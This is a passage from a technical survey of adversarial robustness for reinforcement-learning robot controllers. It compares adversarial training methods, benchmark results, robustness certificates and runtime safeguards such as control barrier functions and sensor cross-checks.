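The simulated runner in Gleave and colleagues' experiment learned to beat one adversary and then lost to the next. Training against observation errors has the same problem, because it prepares a policy only for the errors it includes. Methods differ in how they choose those errors and in what they try to correct. Some reduce the network's sensitivity to its inputs, while others steer the controller away from routes that leave no margin for error.

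### Random errors and chosen errors

The simplest change to ordinary training is to add random sensor noise, as in domain randomization. This discourages the policy from overreacting to a single reading but does little to prepare it for errors that persist or reinforce each other.

For the cart that has to stay on a line, a gain of 0.19 works best against random errors of ±0.1, but a lasting error pushes the cart 0.21 from the line. A gain of 1.1 minimizes the worst-case distance, keeping the cart within 0.11 of the line for any errors in that range, but it raises the typical distance under random errors from 0.046 to 0.11. Training on random noise therefore lowers this controller's gain, while protecting against the worst case requires a higher one.

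Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *ADMISSABLE*, compared training with randomly chosen missing readings to training with deliberately chosen ones. In their simulations, one reading disappears for a whole episode, and the policy receives a zero and a marker showing which reading is missing. In the baseline, every reading is equally likely to disappear. In the adversarial version, a program tests the policy every 5,000 steps with each reading missing in turn, then hides the most important readings more often. They kept some randomness in the choice because always hiding the most important reading could destabilize training and make the policy forget how to cope without the others.

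Each policy's score was its return when the most important reading was missing. Adversarial training did better than random training on all three tasks (Hopper, Walker and Ant), and its advantage grew with the number of readings. The randomly trained policy failed badly on Ant, which has 105 readings. Random training hides any particular Ant reading in only about 1% of episodes, so a policy can depend heavily on one reading without lowering its average return much.

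With only one missing reading, a tester can try every possibility, so this score is a true worst case, apart from chance variation between episodes. The threat is also mild because the policy's input shows which reading is missing, which it would not do if an encoder froze at its last value.

### A penalty for jumpy actions

One defense against errors of limited size in every reading is to attack the policy during ordinary training. When Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2020, Hopper's natural return (its return without an attack) fell from 3,168 to 174 when they attacked half the training steps and to 6 when they attacked all of them. In their 2021 comparison, a similar method kept most of Hopper's natural return (2,755), but its worst-case return was 291, compared with 636 for a policy with no protection. Both versions used fairly weak attacks, which can disrupt learning without preparing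 the policy for stronger ones.

The 2020 paper's own method, *state-adversarial PPO* or SA-PPO, doesn't disturb the robot during training. It instead adds a penalty to the training loss:

κ × ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in *B*(*s*) of Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(*s*))² / σᵢ²

Here μᵢ is the policy's average command for motor *i*, σᵢ is the standard deviation of the random exploration around it, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The outer sum runs over the states the robot visited in the latest batch. For each state, a program searches for the allowed false observation that changes the commands most, using the same search as the maximal action difference attack. Training then adjusts the network to shrink that change.

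The penalty comes from the 2020 paper's bound on lost return, which grows with the total variation distance between the policy's action distributions with and without the error. This distance is at most √(½*D*), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. For two bell curves of equal width, *D* equals ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(*s*))² / σᵢ².

This is a reason to try the penalty, but it is hardly a guarantee. For a single motor, √(½*D*) is half the shift in the average command, measured in units of σ. The bound on lost return was informative only for distances below about 0.01, so it is informative only if no allowed error shifts the average command by more than about 2% of σ. A useful walking controller probably can't meet that requirement. The bound also depends on the worst case over all states, whereas the penalty covers only the visited ones.

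Two methods can estimate the maximum change. Gradient ascent is quick but may miss the worst observation. Convex relaxation encloses each nonlinear unit of the network between linear bounds, which gives an upper bound on the maximum. Lowering this upper bound is therefore guaranteed to limit the true change as well.

SA-PPO works best where the main problem is a fragile network. Zhang and colleagues built a version for video games that penalizes the network if an allowed change to the picture could alter which button it selects. In Pong, an ordinary policy won every point without an attack and lost every point when each pixel could change by 1/255. A policy trained with the penalty won every point in both cases.

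The penalty also raised the simulated humanoid's worst-case return from 884 to 6,074 and its natural return from 5,271 to 6,624. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty can help with hard tasks even when there is no adversary.

On HalfCheetah, however, SA-PPO raised the worst-case return from −660 to 3,028 but lowered the natural return from 7,117 to 3,632 in the 2021 comparison. Since most of the reward is for speed, the robot probably ran about half as fast. A controller has to react to small deviations to correct them, and SA-PPO's penalty discourages these useful reactions along with harmful ones. For the cart, such a penalty favours a lower gain, which leaves the cart more exposed to lasting errors.

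A heavier penalty does not always make a controller more robust. Zhang and colleagues raised κ step by step for Hopper, but the worst-case return never matched that of their later method. At the highest setting, κ = 1, the natural return fell to 1,436.

### An adversary that keeps learning, and a policy that remembers

The later method is *alternating training with learned adversaries*, or ATLA. It puts the learned adversary inside the training loop:

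1. Freeze the adversary. The robot collects a batch of experience while the adversary falsifies its observations, and PPO updates the robot's policy.
2. Freeze the robot's policy. The adversary collects its own batch, and PPO updates it to lower the robot's return.
3. Repeat, with one update on each side per round.

The robot experiences whole episodes of false readings and their consequences, so it can learn to stay away from places where a small error would cause failure. It cannot learn about such places from a smoothness penalty alone. This training takes twice as many simulation steps. A simulator could give the learning algorithm the true state, but Zhang and colleagues found that this produced worse policies than learning from the false observations.

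They also gave the policy a memory by using an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries a summary of past inputs from one step to the next. Past observations can reveal a false reading, as in the grid example. For instance, a walking policy could learn to give less weight to a body speed reading that doesn't fit the last ten joint positions.

The 2021 results show what each addition contributed. Each cell gives the natural return and then the worst-case return.

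| Training | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 |
| PPO with memory | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 |
| ATLA | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 |
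| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 |

Memory alone barely improved robustness, presumably because ordinary training never rewards a policy for checking its readings against one another. Adding an adversary to the training made memory useful.

On Ant, ATLA without memory or a penalty had a worst-case return of 33, compared with 2,511 for SA-PPO. Ant's observation has 111 numbers, and Zhang and colleagues found the smoothness penalty more effective for such large inputs. Combining ATLA, memory and the penalty gave the highest worst-case return on every task, which fits the idea that fragile networks and fragile policies need separate remedies. On HalfCheetah, the combination kept 87% of the ordinary policy's natural return, while SA-PPO kept about half.

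The scores for policies with memory deserve a little more caution than the others. The theorem that reduces finding the worst adversary to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem assumes that the policy acts only on its current observation. The worst attack on a policy with memory may also depend on what the policy remembers.

### Estimating the worst case without training an adversary

Training a second policy is slow, so several newer methods try to avoid it. One from 2022 is WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning). According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, WocaR trains an additional value function that estimates an action's return if an adversary then chooses the most harmful observation errors. It guides the policy with a mixture of this estimate and the ordinary one. WocaR finds the worst case using convex relaxation and a gradient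 search, so it needs no extra simulation steps.

Like ATLA, WocaR addresses the problem of a controller choosing a risky route. In the two-bridge example, the narrow bridge gets a low worst-case value because one wrong step there ends the journey. This works only if the value function has learned what happens after a wrong step.

The off-policy paper proposes VALT (virtual alternative training). It builds on SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it many times, whereas PPO discards each batch soon after using it. ATLA is hard to combine with stored experience because the adversary needs data about the robot's current policy, and the stored data becomes outdated as that policy constantly changes.

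VALT avoids the problem with a simple observation. The adversary gains exactly what the robot loses, so the adversary's value function is the robot's with the sign reversed. The robot's value function therefore already contains what is needed to work out the adversary. In one version of the method, the probability of each false observation ŝ is proportional to

*p*(ŝ | *s*) × exp(−*V*(*s*, ŝ)/α)

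where *p* is uniform over the allowed observations, *V*(*s*, ŝ) is the predicted return if the robot is in state *s* but observes ŝ, and α sets how strongly the adversary prefers harmful errors. Suppose that one false observation leads to a predicted return 10 points lower than another. With α = 10, the more harmful one is 2.7 times as likely. With α = 1, it is 22,000 times as likely. A very large α gives random noise, and a very small one gives the worst case, so this formula connects the two kinds of training. A second version mixes uniform noise with a fixed probability of the worst observation that a gradient search can find.

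The paper's results for SAC-based methods, again with natural return first and the lowest return under any attack second, were:

| Training | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 10,985 / −51 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| SAC with smoothness penalty | 6,350 / 2,026 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |
| VALT, exponential weights | 5,881 / 3,584 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 |
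| VALT, noise plus worst observation | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 |

(On HalfCheetah and Ant, both VALT versions also use the smoothness penalty.)

VALT trained a HalfCheetah controller in one million simulation steps, compared with two million for WocaR and ten million for ATLA. No method did best on every task. On Walker2d, the smoothness penalty alone did best and had almost no downside, but on Ant it was nearly useless. A PPO policy with a smoothness penalty had the highest worst-case return on Ant, 3,196, but it needed ten million steps, compared with three million for VALT.

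More adversarial data does not always help. When every stored observation in the Ant task was false, training with the exponential weights failed because the policy became too pessimistic. An even mix of true and false observations generally worked well.

### The same policy under different attacks

All these worst-case returns depend on the attacks that the testers tried. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained 17 policies per method, picked the one with median performance, and ran six attacks on it. Their SA-PPO policy for Walker2d had a natural return of 4,875 and these returns under attack:

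| Attack | Return |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 4,907 |
| Maximal action difference | 4,833 |
| Learned adversary | 3,356 |
| Robust Sarsa | 2,775 |
| PA-AD | 997 |

The SA-PPO policy scored higher than the three other robustly trained Walker2d policies under the maximal action difference attack, but lower than all three under PA-AD. A tester who used only maximal action difference would have ranked it first and called it almost immune. It scored well under that attack because SA-PPO's penalty minimizes exactly the quantity that the attack maximizes. PA-AD instead learns which changes in action do harm over time.

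A policy's measured robustness can depend heavily on which algorithm trains the adversary. The off-policy paper took a Walker2d policy trained using PPO with a smoothness penalty and tested it against the same kind of learned adversary, trained with either PPO or SAC. The policy scored 4,101 against the PPO-trained adversary and 293 against the SAC-trained one. For Hopper, SAC usually produced the weaker adversary, so neither algorithm is reliably the stronger test.

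Differences between training runs and attack settings also add uncertainty. For WocaR's Walker2d policy, Li and colleagues reported a worst-case return of 1,064, while the off-policy paper reported 3,791. For Ant, Li and colleagues reported the higher return, 1,830 compared with −637. A method chosen from one paper's results could easily perform worse than expected under the other's conditions.

Measuring robustness as a percentage loss of return can also make a poor policy look robust, because a robot that barely moves has little return to lose. One of Li and colleagues' Ant policies lost less than 4% of its return under the worst attack, but its return without an attack was only 1,709, compared with 5,381 for the ordinary policy.

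### Why robustness costs performance

That Ant policy was trained purely for the worst case. The same procedure lowered HalfCheetah's natural return from 5,048 to 1,412 and raised its worst-case return from −213 to 1,079. Li and colleagues argue that the loss comes from a flaw in the training process and that robustness does not require it.

Reinforcement learning of this kind improves a policy in small steps and stops when no small change helps. Li and colleagues picture the possible policies as a landscape in which height is return. The strongest adversary hardly lowers the return of robust policies but lowers that of fragile ones a lot, turning them into deep valleys. If training starts on a low but robust hill, it cannot cross a valley to reach a higher hill. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training got stuck at a poor solution from about a third of the starting policies.

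The proposed remedy, BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization), uses a milder adversary during training. This adversary chooses the observation that most changes the policy's action distribution, instead of the one that most lowers the return, which makes the valleys shallower. Changing the adversary alone raised natural returns by 75% to 156% compared with pure worst-case training. The full method also mixes in ordinary training. On HalfCheetah, it achieved a natural return of 4,837 and a worst-case return of 3,181. On Hopper and Walker2d, its natural return was higher than that of ordinary PPO.

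These results support the claim that bad training causes much of the performance loss that comes with robustness. They don't show that better training eliminates this loss, because Li and colleagues' ordinary HalfCheetah policy was slow to begin with. Ordinary SAC reached 10,985 on HalfCheetah in the off-policy paper, while none of the robustly trained policies in these studies passed 7,500, possibly because very fast running leaves less room for error.

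Natural return is also a somewhat unfair measure of the performance lost to robust training, because it assumes perfect sensors. VALT's more robust HalfCheetah policy had a natural return 45% lower than ordinary SAC's, but under random noise within the same budget it scored 5,900 to SAC's 6,411, only 8% lower. On Ant, ordinary SAC's return fell from 6,583 to 996 under random noise, while VALT with exponential weights still scored 6,552. Real sensors may have smaller errors than this budget allows, in which case the true loss lies between the perfect-sensor and random-noise results. An engineer could measure this loss by testing both policies with noise recorded from the actual robot.

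### An objection from a physical robot

The strongest criticism of these methods comes from an experiment with a physical robot. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) trained a mobile robot to follow a person. An image classifier recognized hand gestures that switched the robot on and off. A second network turned lidar scans into motor commands that kept the robot facing the person from about a metre away. Both networks learned from examples, without a reward.

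Lechner and colleagues generalized adversarial training so that an engineer can specify *safety domains*, sets of inputs that all require the same output. For example, one domain could contain every scan with an obstacle a few centimetres ahead, for which the output must be "stop". The training loss is the average error on the recorded examples plus λ times the largest error in each safety domain, averaged over the domains. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which each domain is a small neighbourhood around one recorded example. If the network is small enough, training can continue until a calculated upper limit on the error in every domain falls below a threshold δ.

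The paper distinguishes three kinds of error that may result. A *transient* error affects an isolated input, as when one scan triggers a wrong turn but all similar scans produce the right command. A *systematic* error affects all inputs, as when the robot always steers slightly too far left. A *conditional* error affects one region of inputs, so the robot might follow well in open space but poorly near walls. According to the paper, adversarially trained controllers show all three.

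On the robot, controllers with ordinary training performed best, although adversarial patterns could make them crash. Controllers trained on safety domains were provably immune to those patterns but performed significantly worse in normal use. The robot tended to perform worse under stricter specifications, and strictness affected performance more than any other factor.

The paper also offers a theorem that the expected error outside the safety domains is at least as large as the expected error inside them. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because one of its assumptions already contains most of the conclusion. Training forces the error inside the domains below δ, and the theorem assumes that the total training loss is at least δ. Lechner and colleagues include this assumption to exclude tasks that the network can fit easily, so the theorem gives no reason to expect harm on those tasks.

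The experiment on the robot is better evidence, but it is limited to one robot that learned by imitation and whose controller includes an image classifier. Training an imitator on false observations only teaches it to reproduce the demonstrated output for a wider range of inputs. A reinforcement learning policy trained on false observations also learns from what happens afterwards, so it can change its route or speed to compensate.

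Newer methods such as BARPO and VALT have reduced the loss of ordinary performance in simulation, but their evidence comes from the standard walking tasks, not physical robots. They therefore don't refute the finding that a controller can become safer against rare error patterns but worse at its ordinary tasks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often those patterns occur and how much damage an ordinary mistake does.

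### Robust methods on a common benchmark

Most of these papers test a method only against the kind of error it was designed for. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 robust methods and six standard ones in one software library with a shared test procedure. Its tests use 273 combinations of disturbance and strength. The disturbances include false observations, altered actions, changed physics and delays.

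In the main comparison of 20 methods, robust training helped on average at all four levels of disturbance, but it helped least at the most severe level, where a robot would need it most. On a scale where 0 and 100 stand for fixed reference returns on each task, its advantage was 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the most severe. Scores fell as the disturbances grew, both with and without robust training.

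ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty scored highest against false observations. It also scored highest against altered actions, which it was not designed for. SAC with domain randomization scored highest under changed physics and delayed actions. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended purpose doesn't fully predict its strengths. Their library does not include WocaR, VALT or BARPO, so their results don't show how the newest methods compare with ATLA.

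Under several disturbances at once, the best online method and the best offline method (one that learns from a fixed set of recorded data) both scored less than half of what they scored undisturbed. In the Hopper task, delays alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot falls over when its corrections arrive late. Changing the physics reduced the score even more.

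## Proofs of robustness and safeguards at run time

A robot that withstands every attack tried in testing may still fail against a new one. A *certificate* is a mathematical guarantee that holds for every perturbation in a stated set, including ones nobody has thought of, provided its assumptions are true.

Some certificates guarantee that the policy's action stays the same, while others guarantee that the return stays above some number or that the robot never enters an unsafe region. Every certificate holds only for an assumed set of perturbations. One that covers tilt errors of up to two degrees does not apply when the sensor is off by three.

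### Choosing the action with the best lowest score

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such bounds to choose the robot's actions. Their controller has a short list of possible actions, and a trained network *Q* predicts the return that follows each one. An ordinary controller of this type takes the action with the highest score at the reported observation. Their method, CARRL, draws a box around that observation, wide enough to contain the true state, and takes the action whose lowest score anywhere in the box is highest:

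*a*\* = the action *a* that maximizes ( min over *s* in the box of *Q*(*s*, *a*) )

Here is an invented example for a delivery robot that approaches a pedestrian:

| Action | Score at the reported observation | Lowest score in the box | Highest score in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | 3 | 12 |
| Brake | 8 | 6 | 9 |

The ordinary controller would go. But going scores only 3 somewhere in the box of possible true observations, perhaps where the pedestrian is half a metre closer than reported. Braking scores at least 6 everywhere in the box, so the certified choice is to brake.

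In a longer version of the work, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Everett, Lütjens and How added a limit on how much this caution can lower the score. No action scores more than 12 in the true state and braking scores at least 6, so braking is at most 6 points worse than the action the robot would have chosen with perfect sensors.

The box can have a different width for each reading, so joint angles and speeds don't have to share a single ε. For a sensor with bell-curve noise, Everett and colleagues suggest a half-width of twice the standard deviation given in the data sheet, which covers the true value 95% of the time. At 50 readings a second, however, about two per second would fall outside the box, and the guarantee would not apply to them.

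The hard part is finding the lowest score in the box, because the exact calculation is NP-complete and in practice too slow to run on most robots. CARRL instead computes a number guaranteed to be no higher than the true minimum. The networks consist of units that output their input *z* if it is positive and zero otherwise. If *z* keeps the same sign throughout the box, the unit is linear there and causes no difficulty.

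CARRL bounds the output of each undecided unit between two parallel lines. If *z* can lie between −1 and 3, the lines are 0.75*z* and 0.75*z* + 0.75. Together, the lines for all the undecided units give the score a lower bound that is linear in the observation. The minimum of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre minus the sum, over all readings, of the half-width times the absolute value of the coefficient. The same kind of convex relaxation can supply the upper limit in SA-PPO's smoothness penalty. The bound is also fast to compute. In the pedestrian task below, choosing an action took 1.85 milliseconds with the bound and 0.30 without it.

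The calculated bound may be too low, and by a different amount for each action. If the program could prove only that braking scores at least 2 and going at least 2.5, the robot would go, which would be the wrong choice even though both bounds are true. In practice this seems to matter little for small boxes. Everett and colleagues compared CARRL with a slower method that gives tighter bounds, and the two chose the same action in over 99% of steps for half-widths below 0.1.

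In Everett and colleagues' main test, a simulated robot moves at constant speed, picks one of 11 headings, and has to pass another agent whose reported position may be wrong. Widening the box reduced collisions under both random noise and deliberate attacks. But beyond a half-width of about 0.2 the reward dropped sharply, and at 2.0 the robot moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal. They say this happens because the bounds become loose for large boxes and because a very cautious robot ends up in situations that its network never encountered in training.

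The box also reduced collisions with an agent that deliberately steered into the robot's path, even though the position readings in that test were correct. A robot that allows for error in the other agent's position keeps more distance from it. The box is thus a partial defense against adversaries that can only move, such as the humanoid that won by lying down, although the threat in this test was simply a collision course.

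The network in the pedestrian task had two layers of 64 units, and only two of its inputs were uncertain. Everett and colleagues also applied the rule to Pong, using a larger network that reads images. The adversary in Pong could only move the ball down by a few whole pixels, so the program tried every possible position and needed no bounds.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that CARRL essentially certifies the stability of the predicted return at each step, not the return the robot will actually earn. That prediction may be wrong, although Everett and colleagues assume that training found the optimal values exactly. Those values describe a future with correct readings, so the certificate covers one decision at a time and does not account for how errors add up over successive steps.

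Continuous motor commands create a further difficulty. Zhang and colleagues observe that nobody can certify that such a command will stay the same, since even a slight change in the observation can shift it slightly. A program can still bound the size of the shift, but they found it hard to derive a bound on the return from this.

### Guarantees from added noise

Randomized smoothing gives a bound on the return by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the policy receives it. If an attacker shifts the readings by much less than σ, the noisy observations have nearly the same distribution with and without the attack, so the attack can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount.

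Kumar and colleagues worked out that amount for whole episodes. Let *p* be the probability that the noisy policy succeeds without an attack. Let *B* be the attacker's budget for the entire episode, calculated by squaring every change to every reading at every step, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Then the probability of success under any attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *B*/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. "Success" can mean any yes-or-no outcome, such as reaching the goal or earning more than a given return. The formula needs no information about the network or the physics. It allows continuous commands, and it holds even if the attacker watches what happens and adapts. To estimate *p*, Kumar and colleagues ran the noisy policy for 10,000 episodes.

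How does this guarantee hold up over time? If the attacker may change each observation by a total length of ε, the budget for *H* steps is ε√*H*. The following values assume that ε is a tenth of σ and that the policy succeeds in 95% of episodes without an attack:

| Steps | Duration at 50 steps a second | *B*/σ | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 0.1 | 94% |
| 100 | 2 s | 1 | 74% |
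| 500 | 10 s | 2.2 | 28% |
| 2,500 | 50 s | 5 | 0.04% |

After less than a minute of walking, the guarantee is worthless. A better proof could not tighten the bound, because Kumar and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which an attacker achieves exactly this bound by using the whole budget on the first reading of the first step. A real robot usually recovers from one bad reading, but the formula can't take that into account because it must also hold for tasks in which one bad reading decides the outcome.

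Their experiments therefore used short episodes. An episode was a single point in Pong, or about 100 steps, and 250 steps in Freeway, another video game. The other two tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill within 999 steps. For Pong and pole balancing, the guaranteed average return was higher than the return of unprotected policies under an actual attack, so the certificates were informative. Kumar and colleagues report that, for a full game of Pong, the certificates do not scale with the length of the game.

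Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, derived reward bounds that loosen with √*H* in the same way, and also certified single actions. For these, the controller averages each action's score over many noisy copies of the observation. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the two highest averages, rescaled so that the lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 1. The chosen action then cannot change as long as the perturbation's length is at most

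*r* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*q*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*q*₂))

For *q*₁ = 0.8 and *q*₂ = 0.6, the radius *r* is 0.29σ. More noise would give a larger radius if *q*₁ and *q*₂ stayed fixed, but it also shrinks the gap between them, so an intermediate σ works best.

For images, these radii cover only very small changes. Wu and colleagues found that a σ of 0.01 to 0.03 suited nearly all their Pong policies. With σ = 0.03, even extreme averages of 0.99 and 0.01 give a radius of only 0.07. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by 1/255 is a change of length 0.33. The Pong policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with a smoothness penalty won every point under attacks of that size, so a policy may withstand far larger changes than smoothing can certify.

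*CROP* also contains a bound that does use the course of the game. At each step, the radii determine which actions an allowed error could trigger. A program simulates every resulting branch, and the lowest return among them is the bound. In Freeway, this bound matched the return under real attacks over a wide range of error sizes, so it was nearly as tight as possible. But the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps, so twenty steps with two possible actions each produce more than a million. In Pong, the method certified a nonzero return only for small errors. It also requires a deterministic simulator, which rules out most physical robots.

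All these guarantees apply only to the smoothed policy, so the robot has to run with the noise or averaging switched on, which can make it less successful at its task. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trains groups of agents to reach their goals without colliding. Smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut their success rate without attacks to about 65% for every method tested. The paper therefore recommends deploying the policies without smoothing and using the certificate only to check how smooth they are. This is sensible, but the deployed policy then has no certificate.

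### Following every possible state

Reachability analysis uses what smoothing ignores, namely how the robot moves. It follows the network and the physics together:

1. Start with a set that contains every state the robot might be in.
2. Widen the set by the largest observation error, which gives every observation the policy might receive.
3. Bound the commands that the network can output for those observations, for example with the linear bounds that CARRL uses.
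4. Apply a model of the physics to all these states and commands, and enclose the results in a simple shape, such as a box.
5. Check whether the shape touches the unsafe region. If it doesn't, repeat from step 2 with the new set.

If the program completes all its steps, no sequence of allowed observation errors can bring the modelled robot into the unsafe region during that time. This guarantee is much more useful than one that the action will not change or that the predicted score will be high.

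A robustness guarantee can sometimes cover all future steps. For the cart that should stay on a line, the gain is 0.6 and observation errors are at most 0.1. Without errors, each step would halve the cart's distance from the line, and the errors add at most 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. If the cart starts within 0.12 of the line, then after one step it is within 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.12 of the line. The same calculation applies to every later step, so the cart stays within 0.12 of the line.

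This method is weak because every overestimate becomes part of the next starting set. Suppose a crude program bounds the cart's position and its command separately, and so ignores that the command always opposes the measured position. If the cart is within *r* of the line, the program's bound for the next step is 1.1*r* + 0.6(*r* + 0.1) = 1.7*r* + 0.06. Starting from 0.12, the bound grows to 41 after ten steps, while the real cart never gets past 0.12. Good tools track such dependencies, but they still overestimate a little at every undecided unit and every nonlinear term in the physics. Over many steps, these overestimates can grow until the computed set touches the unsafe region even though the robot never would.

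Verified systems are small by the standards of robotics. The test problems of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, include a quadrotor model with 12 state variables. Rudin and colleagues' policy for the walking robot ANYmal takes more than a hundred numbers as input, and the analysis would have to handle separate cases for whether each foot touches the ground. Controllers that use cameras are even harder to verify, because the analysis would have to cover every image that a given state could produce. The guarantee applies to the model of the physics, and it carries over to the robot only if the analysis includes a correct bound on the difference between the two.

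### A safety margin for measurement error

A *runtime safeguard* is a component outside the policy that detects bad observations or overrides unsafe actions while the robot operates. One kind comes with its own proof, which does not require analysing the network.

The designer first writes a function *h*(*x*) that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For many robots, *h* changes at a rate of the form *p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, *q*(*x*) is the command's effect, and *p*(*x*) is what happens without it. *h* is called a control barrier function if some available command always satisfies

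*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)*u* ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

with a positive constant α. Far from the boundary, *h* may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so the robot can't cross. The safeguard passes on the policy's command if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that does.

This assumes that the safeguard knows the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. If the measured state x̂ is within ε of the true one, the command must satisfy a stricter condition:

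*p*(x̂) + *q*(x̂)*u* + α*h*(x̂) ≥ ε(*L*ₚ + α*L*ₕ + *L*_q‖*u*‖)

Each *L* is the most that the function in its subscript can change per unit change in the state, so the measurement error can change the left side by no more than the right side. If the condition holds for the measured state, the original inequality therefore holds for the true state.

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall and must stay at least half a metre away. Then *h* is the distance minus 0.5. With α = 1 per second, the condition limits the approach speed, in metres per second, to the measured distance minus 0.5 minus ε. At a measured two metres, the limit is 1.2 with ε = 0.3, instead of 1.5 with ε = 0. At a measured 0.7 metres with ε = 0.3, the robot has to back away at 0.1 metres per second or faster, although it may be at a safe distance. If there is another wall behind it, perhaps no command satisfies both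 conditions. Too large an ε causes the same problem here as too large a box does in CARRL.

Too small an ε is more dangerous. If the distance sensor fails and reports three metres when the wall is one metre away, the policy speeds up. The safeguard calculates its speed limit from the same wrong reading and permits 2.2 metres per second, instead of the 0.2 that a correct reading would permit. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the measurement error stays within ε, and nothing in the safeguard's input reveals that this assumption is false. This problem affects any safeguard that shares its only sensor with the policy. Such a safeguard can correct the policy's mistakes when the measurement is correct, but a false measurement makes both fail at once.

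### Checking one sensor against another

A second sensor that works on a different principle helps with this. Suppose the robot also has an ultrasonic sensor. When both sensors are healthy, the ultrasonic one is off by at most 0.25 metres and the main one by at most 0.05 metres. Their readings can then differ by up to 0.3 metres, so an alarm threshold below that would cause false alarms.

As long as the ultrasonic sensor is working properly and the alarm has not gone off, the main reading can be off by at most 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 metres. The designer can use this number as ε in the barrier condition. The cross-check then detects large errors, and the margin allows for those too small to detect. In the example, the robot would stop before the false reading of three metres caused harm, provided it checks often enough and can brake in time.

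Cross-checking sensors relies on at least one of them being right. With two sensors, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. A third allows a majority vote, but the vote is unreliable if two sensors fail from a common cause, such as fog in front of two cameras. Drone designers have extended the idea to estimators that tolerate attacks on some of their sensors.

Other detectors examine a single stream of data for signs of tampering, or use a network trained on examples of bad observations. Everett and colleagues note that such defences offer no guarantees and have often failed against attacks more sophisticated than those their designers tried. A learned detector, like an adversarially trained policy, can be relied on only for errors that resemble its training data. False alarms also add up quickly on a robot. At 50 checks a second, a detector that raises a false alarm in one check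 out of 10,000 will raise one every 200 seconds on average.

### What to do after an alarm

A robot must still act after an alarm. A slow delivery robot can usually stop, but a drone has to keep flying, and a legged robot that cuts its motors in mid-stride falls over. The safeguard therefore needs a fallback controller, ideally one that does not depend on the suspect sensor.

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2020) trains the detector and the fallback together, without access to the original policy's network. A search program first looks for states close to the robot's normal path from which the policy would fail, for instance because the body would sink below a safe height. The detector is a classifier trained with runs from these states as examples of danger and successful runs as examples of safety. The fallback is a second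 policy trained to bring the robot back, with a reward for reaching states classified as safe and for keeping a distance from the limits. The original policy controls the robot unless the detector raises an alarm.

The test systems included simulated humanoid and four-legged robots and a model of an F16 fighter jet with 16 state variables. Xiong and colleagues report much better robustness without a noticeable loss of performance. However, their perturbations change the robot's actual state, as a bump in the ground or turbulence would, and the classifier receives the correct new state. The results therefore support using this design against pushes and unlucky positions. With a false observation, both the classifier and the fallback policy would respond to a state that the robot isn't in.

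### Repairing the image before the policy

Some bad observations still contain most of the information the policy needs. A program can try to restore these observations instead of raising an alarm, so that the same policy can continue.

In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on a Piper robot arm with one fixed camera and one on its wrist. The policy was π₀.₅, a network with three billion parameters that turns camera images, joint positions and a written instruction into motion. They fine-tuned it on 193 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm. They placed a much smaller repair network in front of the policy. For each image, this network picks one of seven specialized experts and adds that expert's correction to the pixels. They trained it on pairs of images, each consisting of a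 clean image and a copy with artificial rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, darkness or compression errors.

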